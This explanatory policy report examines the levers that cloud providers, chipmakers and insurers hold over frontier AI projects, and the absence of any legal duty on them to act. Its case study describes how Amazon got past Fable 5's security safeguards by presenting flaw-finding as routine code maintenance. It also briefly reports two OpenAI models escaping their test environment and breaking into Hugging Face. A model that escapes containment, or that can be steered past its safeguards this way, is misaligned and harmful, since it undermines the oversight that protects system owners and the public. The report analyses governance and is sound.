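# Cloud providers, chipmakers and insurers: powers to constrain a dangerous AI project, and no duty to use them

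## What these firms control and what the law asks of them

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems of their time (frontier models), rely on other firms. They buy or rent compute, the processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, and they buy insurance against lawsuits and cyberattacks. Their suppliers therefore hold practical powers, or levers, over other companies' AI projects. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's servers, a chipmaker can decline to ship, and an insurer can refuse cover or attach conditions to it. In June 2026, two models went offline because of a cloud provider's finding. But no law gives any of these firms a mandate, meaning a legal duty and authority to receive warnings that a model is dangerous and to decide what to do about them.

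### From chip to model

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips on which developers outside China train their models. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and AMD sells a rival line. All four have their AI chips made by a contract manufacturer, nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. China has a separate and weaker supply chain, in which Huawei designs chips and SMIC makes them.

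The finished chips go into data centres. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent compute from providers. The largest providers are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which together received roughly three-fifths of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. Oracle, SpaceX and the specialist firm CoreWeave also rent out compute.

The list of frontier developers is short too. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, joined President Trump in signing a voluntary safety accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The five companies other than Nvidia make up most of the American frontier.

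Several of these companies operate at more than one step. Google designs chips, rents out compute and trains frontier models. SpaceX does the last two. Nvidia part-owns several of its customers. According to Bloomberg's *Nvidia backs OpenAI in massive Ohio AI hub* (2026), it has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, given CoreWeave a financial backstop, and in August disclosed that it held $21 billion of SpaceX stock. So a supplier that restrains a dangerous project will often be restraining either a competitor, which makes its motives look suspect, or a company it partly owns, which costs it money.

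Insurers sell developers cover for liability, cyberattacks and damaged property, and pass part of their largest risks to a small group of reinsurers, such as Munich Re and Swiss Re, that insure the insurers. An American developer may lawfully train and sell a model with no cover for harm the model does to others. Insurers therefore influence developers indirectly, through the price of cover and through investors, lenders and customers who want proof of cover before they sign a contract.

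### What a warning needs

A third-party finding is evidence of danger from someone other than a model's developer. For example, an outside researcher might find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, that reliably produces usable help with a biological weapon. For such a finding to change anything, someone has to receive it, judge whether it is true and how bad it is, have the authority to decide what to do, and act on the decision. Different organisations can do these four things, but all four are necessary.

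In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who steered the European Union's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). European officials were then days away from gaining the power to demand access to such models.

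The private firms can manage some of the steps today:

| Firm | Receive | Judge | Authority | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip designer | No channel for model dangers; takes reports of smuggled chips | Has AI experts, but no access to the buyer's model | Over future orders; little over chips already sold | Can withhold the next shipment |
| Chip factory | No | No | Over chip designers, not developers | Only by halting a designer's production, which hits every buyer |
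| Compute provider | Abuse and security desks | In part, if it also builds or hosts models | Whatever the customer's contract allows | Can suspend service quickly |
| Insurer | Through applications and claims | In part, through underwriting (its assessment of a risk) | When it sells or renews a policy | Can raise the price, add conditions or refuse |

Compute providers come closest to having all four, but their abuse desks are set up to handle complaints about spam, malware and stolen content. A report that a customer's model has a hazardous capability fits none of the usual categories. Amazon, Google and Microsoft employ researchers who could assess such a report, while a company that only rents out servers may employ none. A customer who trains a model on rented servers does not normally show the model to the provider.

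### Ability, permission and duty

Much of the argument about these firms fails to distinguish ability, permission and duty. A firm's ability to stop or hinder a project depends on technical and commercial facts. Its permission to do so without owing the customer damages depends mostly on its contract. It has a duty to act only if the law lets someone penalise or sue it for doing nothing.

A cloud company can suspend or end a customer's access, but whether it is permitted to do so depends on its terms of service, which typically forbid unlawful or harmful uses and reserve a right to suspend. Cutting off a customer who has broken no term may be a breach of contract, however alarming the customer's model is. Chipmakers and insurers have the most freedom before a sale, because a business in the United States may generally choose its customers, within the limits of competition and discrimination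 law. Once a chip is sold, it belongs to the buyer. Many US states let an insurer cancel a policy midterm only on listed grounds such as non-payment or misrepresentation, so it may have to wait for the annual renewal.

A firm can also have a duty it cannot carry out. American law forbids Nvidia to send its advanced chips to China without a licence. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips there. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe members of both parties as incredulous. Whatever Huang knew, the episode suggests that a chipmaker can lose track of its chips soon after selling them, even where the law gives it strong reason to track them.

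### The common-law default

In the common law, the judge-made law of the United States, England and several other countries, a person has no general duty to protect a stranger from someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, recognizes no duty to control a third person's conduct to prevent physical harm to another unless a special relationship exists. English courts reach similar results. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords held that the owners of an empty cinema did not have to compensate their neighbours after vandals broke in and started a fire that spread.

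The closest American precedent for technology suppliers is probably *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the group by leaving its supporters on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, and observed that the family had identified no duty requiring communication services to drop customers after discovering illicit use. The case concerned social media and an anti-terrorism statute, so it does not settle what a compute provider owes to the victims of a customer's model, but it shows the Court's reluctance to require companies to cut off customers because they know of their wrongdoing.

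There are exceptions, and each might give a victim's lawyer something to work with:

- **Special relationships.** In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and did. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Courts have found similar duties in those who have charge of a dangerous person, such as prisons, and in those who have the victim in their care, such as hotels. A contract to rent servers does not much resemble either.
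- **Creating the risk.** The default protects bystanders. A cloud company that helped to design or train the model would have a weaker claim to be one than a company that only supplied electricity and processors.
- **Negligent entrustment.** Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver can be liable for the crash. A victim could argue that a provider which went on renting out compute after a credible warning did the same thing. The doctrine grew up around physical objects, and a court would have to stretch it to cover a service.
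- **Voluntary undertakings.** A firm that takes on the protection of others, and does it carelessly, can be liable if it made matters worse or if people relied on it. This one has an awkward side effect, because a provider that opened a desk for AI warnings might acquire a liability that a provider without a desk does not have.

Legislatures have also imposed quite a few duties on these firms by statute. Export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals, bind chipmakers most tightly. Sanctions law bars chipmakers, cloud companies and insurers from dealing with listed people, companies and governments. In the United States, online service providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to a national clearing house. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting companies, including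 cloud firms, to alert the police when they learn of information that points to a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Cloud firms in the EU must also report serious security incidents in their own services. Courts can order any of these companies to hand over records, and insurance regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to pay claims.

These duties depend on who the customer is, where the goods are going, or whether somebody has broken the law. None of them applies to a law-abiding company in San Francisco whose model could help a novice make a pathogen. The Digital Services Act comes closest, because it covers crimes that are likely to happen as well as past ones. But it still requires a suspected crime, and a model's dangerous capability does not count as one.

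### Who receives developers' safety reports

Lawmakers have so far placed the duty to report to public bodies on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature reasoned in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) that timely reports let the government monitor, assess and respond to emerging threats. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties. Members of the public, including outside researchers, may also report incidents to the office.

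The law is narrow, partly by design. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, its sponsors dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. For the same reason, they raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, which has heavier duties, from $100 million to $500 million. Under the statute, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in at a software company does not qualify, and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the OpenAI incident fell outside the law.

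The state has also not settled what the office does with a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out the law, lists how to sort incident information among the design choices the state still has to make. SB 53 also does not let the office halt a model. Recommendations the state published on 18 November 2026 would fill that gap. They include wider incident reporting and a new power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

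The EU has gone furthest in giving the body that receives incident reports the power to act on them. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Any person or company can file a complaint about a suspected breach, and a panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a risky model. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety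 incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The weak point is probably the office's ability to assess what it receives, as its evaluation unit was reported to have 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The US federal government relies on agreements with companies. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after an order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's main point of contact for testing, under voluntary agreements and with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share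 early versions of their models with the center, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

CAISSI can therefore judge a model if the developer hands it over, but it cannot order anyone to stop. Its capacity to judge is also in some doubt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, described a center with no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had recently been asked by the White House to report to it informally. Three bills now before Congress would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models.

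The September accord adds auditors, but they do not report to any official body with the power to intervene. Its signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by 31 December 2026, and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord carries no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon, two of the three largest compute providers, did not sign it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Nvidia, Google and SpaceX signed, but none of the commitments with deadlines covers what customers do with these companies' chips or servers.

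## How a cloud provider's finding took two models offline in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted companies for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Both were offline three days later. Amazon, which supplies much of Anthropic's compute and is among its largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive had told the government.

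### The model and the finding

Anthropic had kept its Mythos models from the public because of their hacking ability. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier version, from April, that could find unknown flaws in heavily scrutinised code and combine them into a working attack. Twelve American firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, got it first so that they could repair their own software before criminals had similar tools.

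One of Fable's main safeguards was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to refuse many harmless requests too, so a user who slipped past them would probably get something harmless. Anthropic said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic had also disclosed that Britain's AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, more autonomous tasks within days.

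Amazon's researchers tested Fable in the days after its release. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the account of Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the researchers' report at Anthropic's request. Fable refused a direct request to look for security flaws in some code, but did much the same work when the researchers presented it as routine maintenance. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, and an attacker could use the same information. According to Anthropic, Fable also wrote code in one case demonstrating how to exploit the flaw.

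People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly informed Anthropic of the finding. Up to this point it was an ordinary bug report. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg (*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026) that the normal remedy for a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it patch the flaw.

### A phone call and an order

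On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other laboratories. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger of AI-assisted attacks on the financial system, but no law or procedure made him the person to receive such a report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

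According to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes, starting at 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

Officials call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately, for something it could previously export freely. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but it had never used one to restrict access to an AI model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable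 way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. The Miami Herald reported that a spokesperson had confirmed that Amazon's cloud customers lost access too.

Amazon rented servers to Anthropic and offered Fable 5 on its cloud platform, but it did not withdraw either service, and neither Axios nor Fortune reported any threat to do so. Removing Fable from Amazon's platform would have achieved little, because customers could still have reached it through Google, Microsoft or Anthropic itself. Withholding servers would have hurt every Anthropic product and might have breached a contract. Telling an official did Amazon far less harm, led to the models going offline for everyone, and left the decision to someone else. Amazon still suffered some embarrassment. One engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that the company had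 "snitched".

### Where the accounts differ

The people involved disagree even about how the conversation began. Axios reported that Amazon called officials to share an urgent report, while Fortune reported that Jassy raised the matter in passing. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon's spokesperson declined to discuss details but said it was "not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", which is compatible with all three accounts.

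The difference matters to anyone treating the case as a precedent. If the government asked, Amazon was acting as a consultant, and a provider that nobody consults might keep a similar finding to itself. The accounts in which Amazon's call was about an unrelated subject suggest that the finding reached the Treasury partly by luck.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about nearly everything that happened next. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, gave the administration's version in a post on 13 June. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the post in detail. Unnamed officials and people close to Anthropic gave their accounts to Nolan and to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026).

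| Point in dispute | The administration and people close to it | Anthropic and people close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to release Fable | Anthropic failed to honour a June executive order and knew a jailbreak was possible | The government explicitly approved the release |
| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours asking Anthropic to act, and the order was a last resort | The first warning came with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat |
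| Anthropic's response | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the problem |
| Seriousness | The bypass opened the way to a cyberweapon | The bypass was narrow and exposed minor flaws that other public models could find |

Most of this account comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute. Amodei probably did decline to withdraw the model when officials first asked. Politico reported this, and it fits Anthropic's public position that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. It is much less clear whether he also refused to repair the safeguards. He may have said he thought the problem was minor, and officials who thought it was serious may have taken that as a refusal. A 90-minute deadline left little time to clear that up.

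The argument about permission is hard to settle because the rules were a week old when Fable came out. The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme that let developers give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly stated that it did not require a government licence.

### Who judged the finding

Within about a day, Jassy's warning reached Bessent, Lutnick issued an order and Anthropic complied. Probably no one in government had properly assessed the finding by then. Gizmodo reported that Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. That evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

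Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department as head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body. He also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, had not reviewed the order, and said no such review was necessary.

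Kessler did not describe the evaluation. The government had been studying Mythos for months, so it may have formed a view of the underlying model long before Amazon called, but that view would not have shown how much of the model's ability Amazon's bypass released. The center's researchers later tested both the original and the repaired safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they agreed both were extraordinarily strong. The order is hard to explain if the center already held that view of the original safeguards on 12 June, and if it had not yet tested them, the government acted before its own experts had assessed them.

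Moussouris was the only outside reviewer the press identified at the time. She had helped the Defense Department set up its programme for paying people who report security flaws, and had served on government advisory boards. She concluded that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day, and that the response was out of proportion to the report. But the company under suspicion had chosen her, and officials speaking to Axios dismissed her as a "radical Democrat". Nobody trusted by both sides had read the report and given an opinion.

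Anthropic later published tests in which several less capable models, including its older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Every model it tried could also produce the one exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others agreed with it. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, went further, reporting that Amazon's own tests had found the same behaviour in every frontier model Amazon tried, including its own. This is the weakest evidence, since Amazon has not discussed its findings in public.

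Security executives made the same case in an open letter to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" according to SC Media. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised it, and nearly 150 people had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely good, and that withdrawing them hurt defenders while adversaries kept improving. The signatories were defenders who wanted the tool back, which does not make them wrong but does mean that the letter was not a neutral assessment.

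The administration had a better argument than these critics allowed. According to Sacks, only the safeguards kept ordinary subscribers from using Mythos's full hacking ability. If so, even a bypass that at first yields something trivial is worrying, because of the abilities the safeguards hold back. An official told Axios that other companies' models raised no such concern because none had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic replied that a narrow bypass reveals little about the rest of the safeguards, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The dispute therefore depended on whether Amazon's technique could be extended, a technical question that researchers could have started investigating within days.

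Moussouris had written that Amazon's bypass could not meaningfully be fixed without weakening the model for defenders. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, so the kind of fix Sacks had asked for was possible. But the classifier also makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during routine coding, as Moussouris had warned.

CNAS proposed that the center and the National Security Agency run a permanent process for such reports. They would reproduce each new jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate its severity before officials chose a response. The executive order of 2 June had already provided for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to handle jailbreak reports as well. The government was still setting it up when Jassy called.

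### Reports of Chinese access

The government may have had other reasons to act. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It remained unclear which group it was, how it got in and how the White House found out. According to Nolan, the same outlet, Semafor, reported more specifically that officials suspected the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. If true, that would make the finding far more serious than its technical content suggests. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company already blocked users in China.

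Officials had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a few weeks before Fable's release, because it had given a foreign telecoms firm access to Mythos and they believed the firm had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly revoked the access. Some news reports identified the firm as South Korea's SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Relations were also bad because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk.

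Amazon's warning therefore reached officials who were already inclined to restrict Anthropic. The same report about another company's model might have led to no action, and Anthropic's tests suggest that such a report would have been easy to write. Jassy had told Bessent that all the frontier models worried him, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

### Doubts about the legal basis

Under American export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users receive only answers to their requests. The weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the provider's servers.

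*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains why this is a problem for the order. The Commerce Department itself had classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and had held that a technology is not released just because someone could access it. Lutnick's letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, but it restricted foreign nationals from all countries, including allies.

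Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and thought the government's framework at least plausible on its face. Weights are clearly technology. Some of a model's answers might be too, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks. He doubted that remote use of a model was an export. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. An order covering only the weights would not have affected public access, but it would have locked out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

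Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company, brought the one lawsuit that challenged the order directly on a customer's behalf. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once the government had lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the law firm that represented it. The legal power that made Amazon's warning so effective is therefore untested in court, and a developer that fought a similar order might win.

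### The settlement and its aftermath

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 18 June two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions, including who had evaluated the model, whether the worrying ability was unique to it, and who would decide when it could return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

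Lutnick's letter lists three commitments Anthropic made in exchange: to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter contains no criteria for doing so and no provision for a hearing or an appeal. The order hurt the firm's client, but the clause the firm quotes is clear.

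Anthropic's public version is more specific:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
- Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and notify the government of them, and will take part in the new clearinghouse.
- It will provide staff and compute for joint research and government testing.
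- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

Anthropic also opened a channel for outside researchers to submit suspected jailbreaks, promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main reporting channels, and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It is now better able to receive a finding like Amazon's, and the government should hear of serious ones from Anthropic itself. But these commitments bind only Anthropic, so Amazon can still take its next finding to any official it chooses or decide not to report it.

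On 26 June, after discussions with the administration, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6. At the July hearing Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward.

Five Democratic senators objected to this way of governing in a letter of 4 August (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They asked the administration how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and whether an accused developer would get notice, a chance to submit technical evidence and an appeal. They also asked whether independent experts could help set the benchmarks, and under what legal authority.

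## How a cloud provider can cut off a customer, and what it can see

Amazon left Anthropic's servers running in June 2026, but cloud companies routinely cut off ordinary customers, mostly over unpaid bills, spam and hacked accounts. They would follow much the same steps with a frontier developer, except that someone would have to decide whether a dangerous model counts as a breach.

### From complaint to shutdown

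A cut-off starts with a trigger, often the provider's own software detecting unusual activity, such as a rented server probing thousands of other machines for weaknesses. Other triggers are outside complaints, failed payments and court orders. Staff then match the event to a clause in the customer's contract. For a small account this may take minutes, and software may do it alone. For a customer worth billions of dollars a year, lawyers and senior executives would almost certainly take over.

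The provider then notifies the customer, usually by email to the address on the account, either before it acts or as it does so.

A cloud provider suspends a customer mostly by changing the account's permissions. Whenever the customer starts a machine or opens a stored file, the provider's control system checks that the account may do so, and the provider can set that system to refuse some or all requests. The provider can also disconnect a single machine from the network, or shut down running machines, which wipes their working memory.

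Wiping the memory does limited damage to a training run, because developers plan for breakdowns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta, about one every three hours. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can restart. A developer with a recent checkpoint stored elsewhere loses a few hours of work, plus the time it needs to find other chips.

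A provider that suspends a customer normally keeps the customer's stored data, though the customer cannot access it and usually continues to pay. If the provider later ends the contract, it deletes the data. Under the standard terms, the same rules apply to a model's weights as to any other customer file. This is a problem when the model is dangerous, because returning the weights lets the developer run the model elsewhere, and deleting them may destroy evidence that an investigator needs.

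### The standard terms

The three largest providers publish standard terms and revise them often. The table compares the versions they published in 2025.

| | Amazon Web Services | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main grounds for suspension | Use that "poses a security risk to the Service Offerings or any third party"; possible liability; any breach | Material breach, including breach of the acceptable-use policy | Breach of the acceptable-use policy; threats to Google's own service; legal necessity |
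| Notice | Can suspend "immediately upon notice" | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act at once | 24 hours to correct a policy breach; none in urgent cases |
| Ending the contract without cause | 30 days' notice | 60 days' notice, but existing subscriptions run their course | 30 days' notice |
| Data after the contract ends | 30 days to retrieve it, unless Amazon ended the contract for cause | 90 days to retrieve it, then deletion | Short recovery period, then deletion within 180 days |

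Amazon has the most room to cut off a customer, because it only has to determine that the customer's use poses a security risk to someone. A model that helps strangers break into computers could arguably qualify. Google and Microsoft depend more on their acceptable-use policies, which forbid activities such as lawbreaking, malware and attacks on networks. A developer that had trained a hazardous model but done nothing unlawful with it would probably have broken neither policy. Microsoft also promises to suspend a service "only to the extent reasonably necessary", so it would have to consider whether to cut off one project or the whole company.

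A provider that is unsure of its grounds for cutting off a customer can end the contract without cause. It then doesn't have to prove anything, but it must give the customer a month or two of notice.

These terms are written for ordinary customers. Frontier developers negotiate their own contracts and keep most of the wording confidential. The prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, showed compute deals lasting from one to 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer making commitments of that length would normally want protection against a supplier that can end the contract at a month's notice. But a developer short of chips may have to accept whatever terms it is offered, as Anthropic's dealings with SpaceX suggest.

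### What a provider sees

To bill a customer, a provider has to record who holds the account, how they pay, and which chips they used, where and for how long. It also sees where people log in from. The provider's engineers will have helped plan a very large customer's installation. A small customer who wants to hide can rent through a reseller or a shell company, so that the name on the account may reveal little.

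The record of chip use is enough for a rough estimate of how much training a customer could have done:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

A data centre's owner can estimate how long a large training run would take without looking at any files. Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, has about 220,000 Nvidia chips. If they all match the H100, a 2022 design that manages about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a run achieves 35% of that peak, the site performs about 8 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, it could reach 10^26 operations, the threshold above which California's SB 53 applies to a model, in about 15 days.

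The result is only an upper limit, because an hour of chip time costs the same whether the chip is training a model, answering customers' questions or running a small experiment. Network traffic and power use help to tell these apart. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Meta's engineers described power swings of tens of megawatts. Traffic inside the data centre is heavy, but little of it leaves the building. A model serving the public exchanges data with the outside world all day and is busiest when its users are awake.

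Training is becoming harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Operators smooth out the power swings of training with batteries or dummy calculations. Developers also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Much of that work is generating answers, so it can look like ordinary use from outside.

Anthropic considers even this limited view sensitive. According to Forlini, the company warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs and use what they learn in their own strategies.

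A provider cannot tell from any of these records what a model can do. The software that keeps customers apart on shared machines also keeps out most of the provider's staff. Customers encrypt their files, sometimes with keys that the provider does not hold. Providers also promise not to look at customers' content except to run the service or obey the law, and anyone proposing closer monitoring has to take those promises into account.

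A provider sees more when it runs the finished model itself. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell access to other companies' models on their own platforms, where users' requests pass through the provider's systems and software can scan them for abuse. Amazon's researchers did not need that access to find their jailbreak of Fable, since any subscriber could have typed the same requests. While a model is still in training, nobody outside the developer can send it requests, and the provider would usually know only that a very large job was running.

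### Renting a whole data centre

In a shared cloud, the provider's software sits between each customer and the hardware. The provider can therefore measure each customer's usage separately and suspend one customer without disturbing the others.

A developer that leases an entire data centre may install its own software and bring its own engineers. The landlord still controls the building, electricity, cooling and network connection. It knows whose work the machines are doing, but may not be able to see the individual jobs. It can stop everything by cutting the power or the network, but that also stops any harmless work the tenant is doing there.

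SpaceX's lease to Anthropic falls somewhere between these arrangements. SpaceX owns the chips and calls the contracts cloud services agreements, but in May 2026 Anthropic took all of Colossus 1's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had already moved the training of its own model, Grok, to a newer site, Colossus 2.

### Musk's condition

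Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic "misanthropic" in February, but in May he wrote that he had spent time with its senior staff and was impressed. He added that SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that took the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if a company's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), who quotes the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

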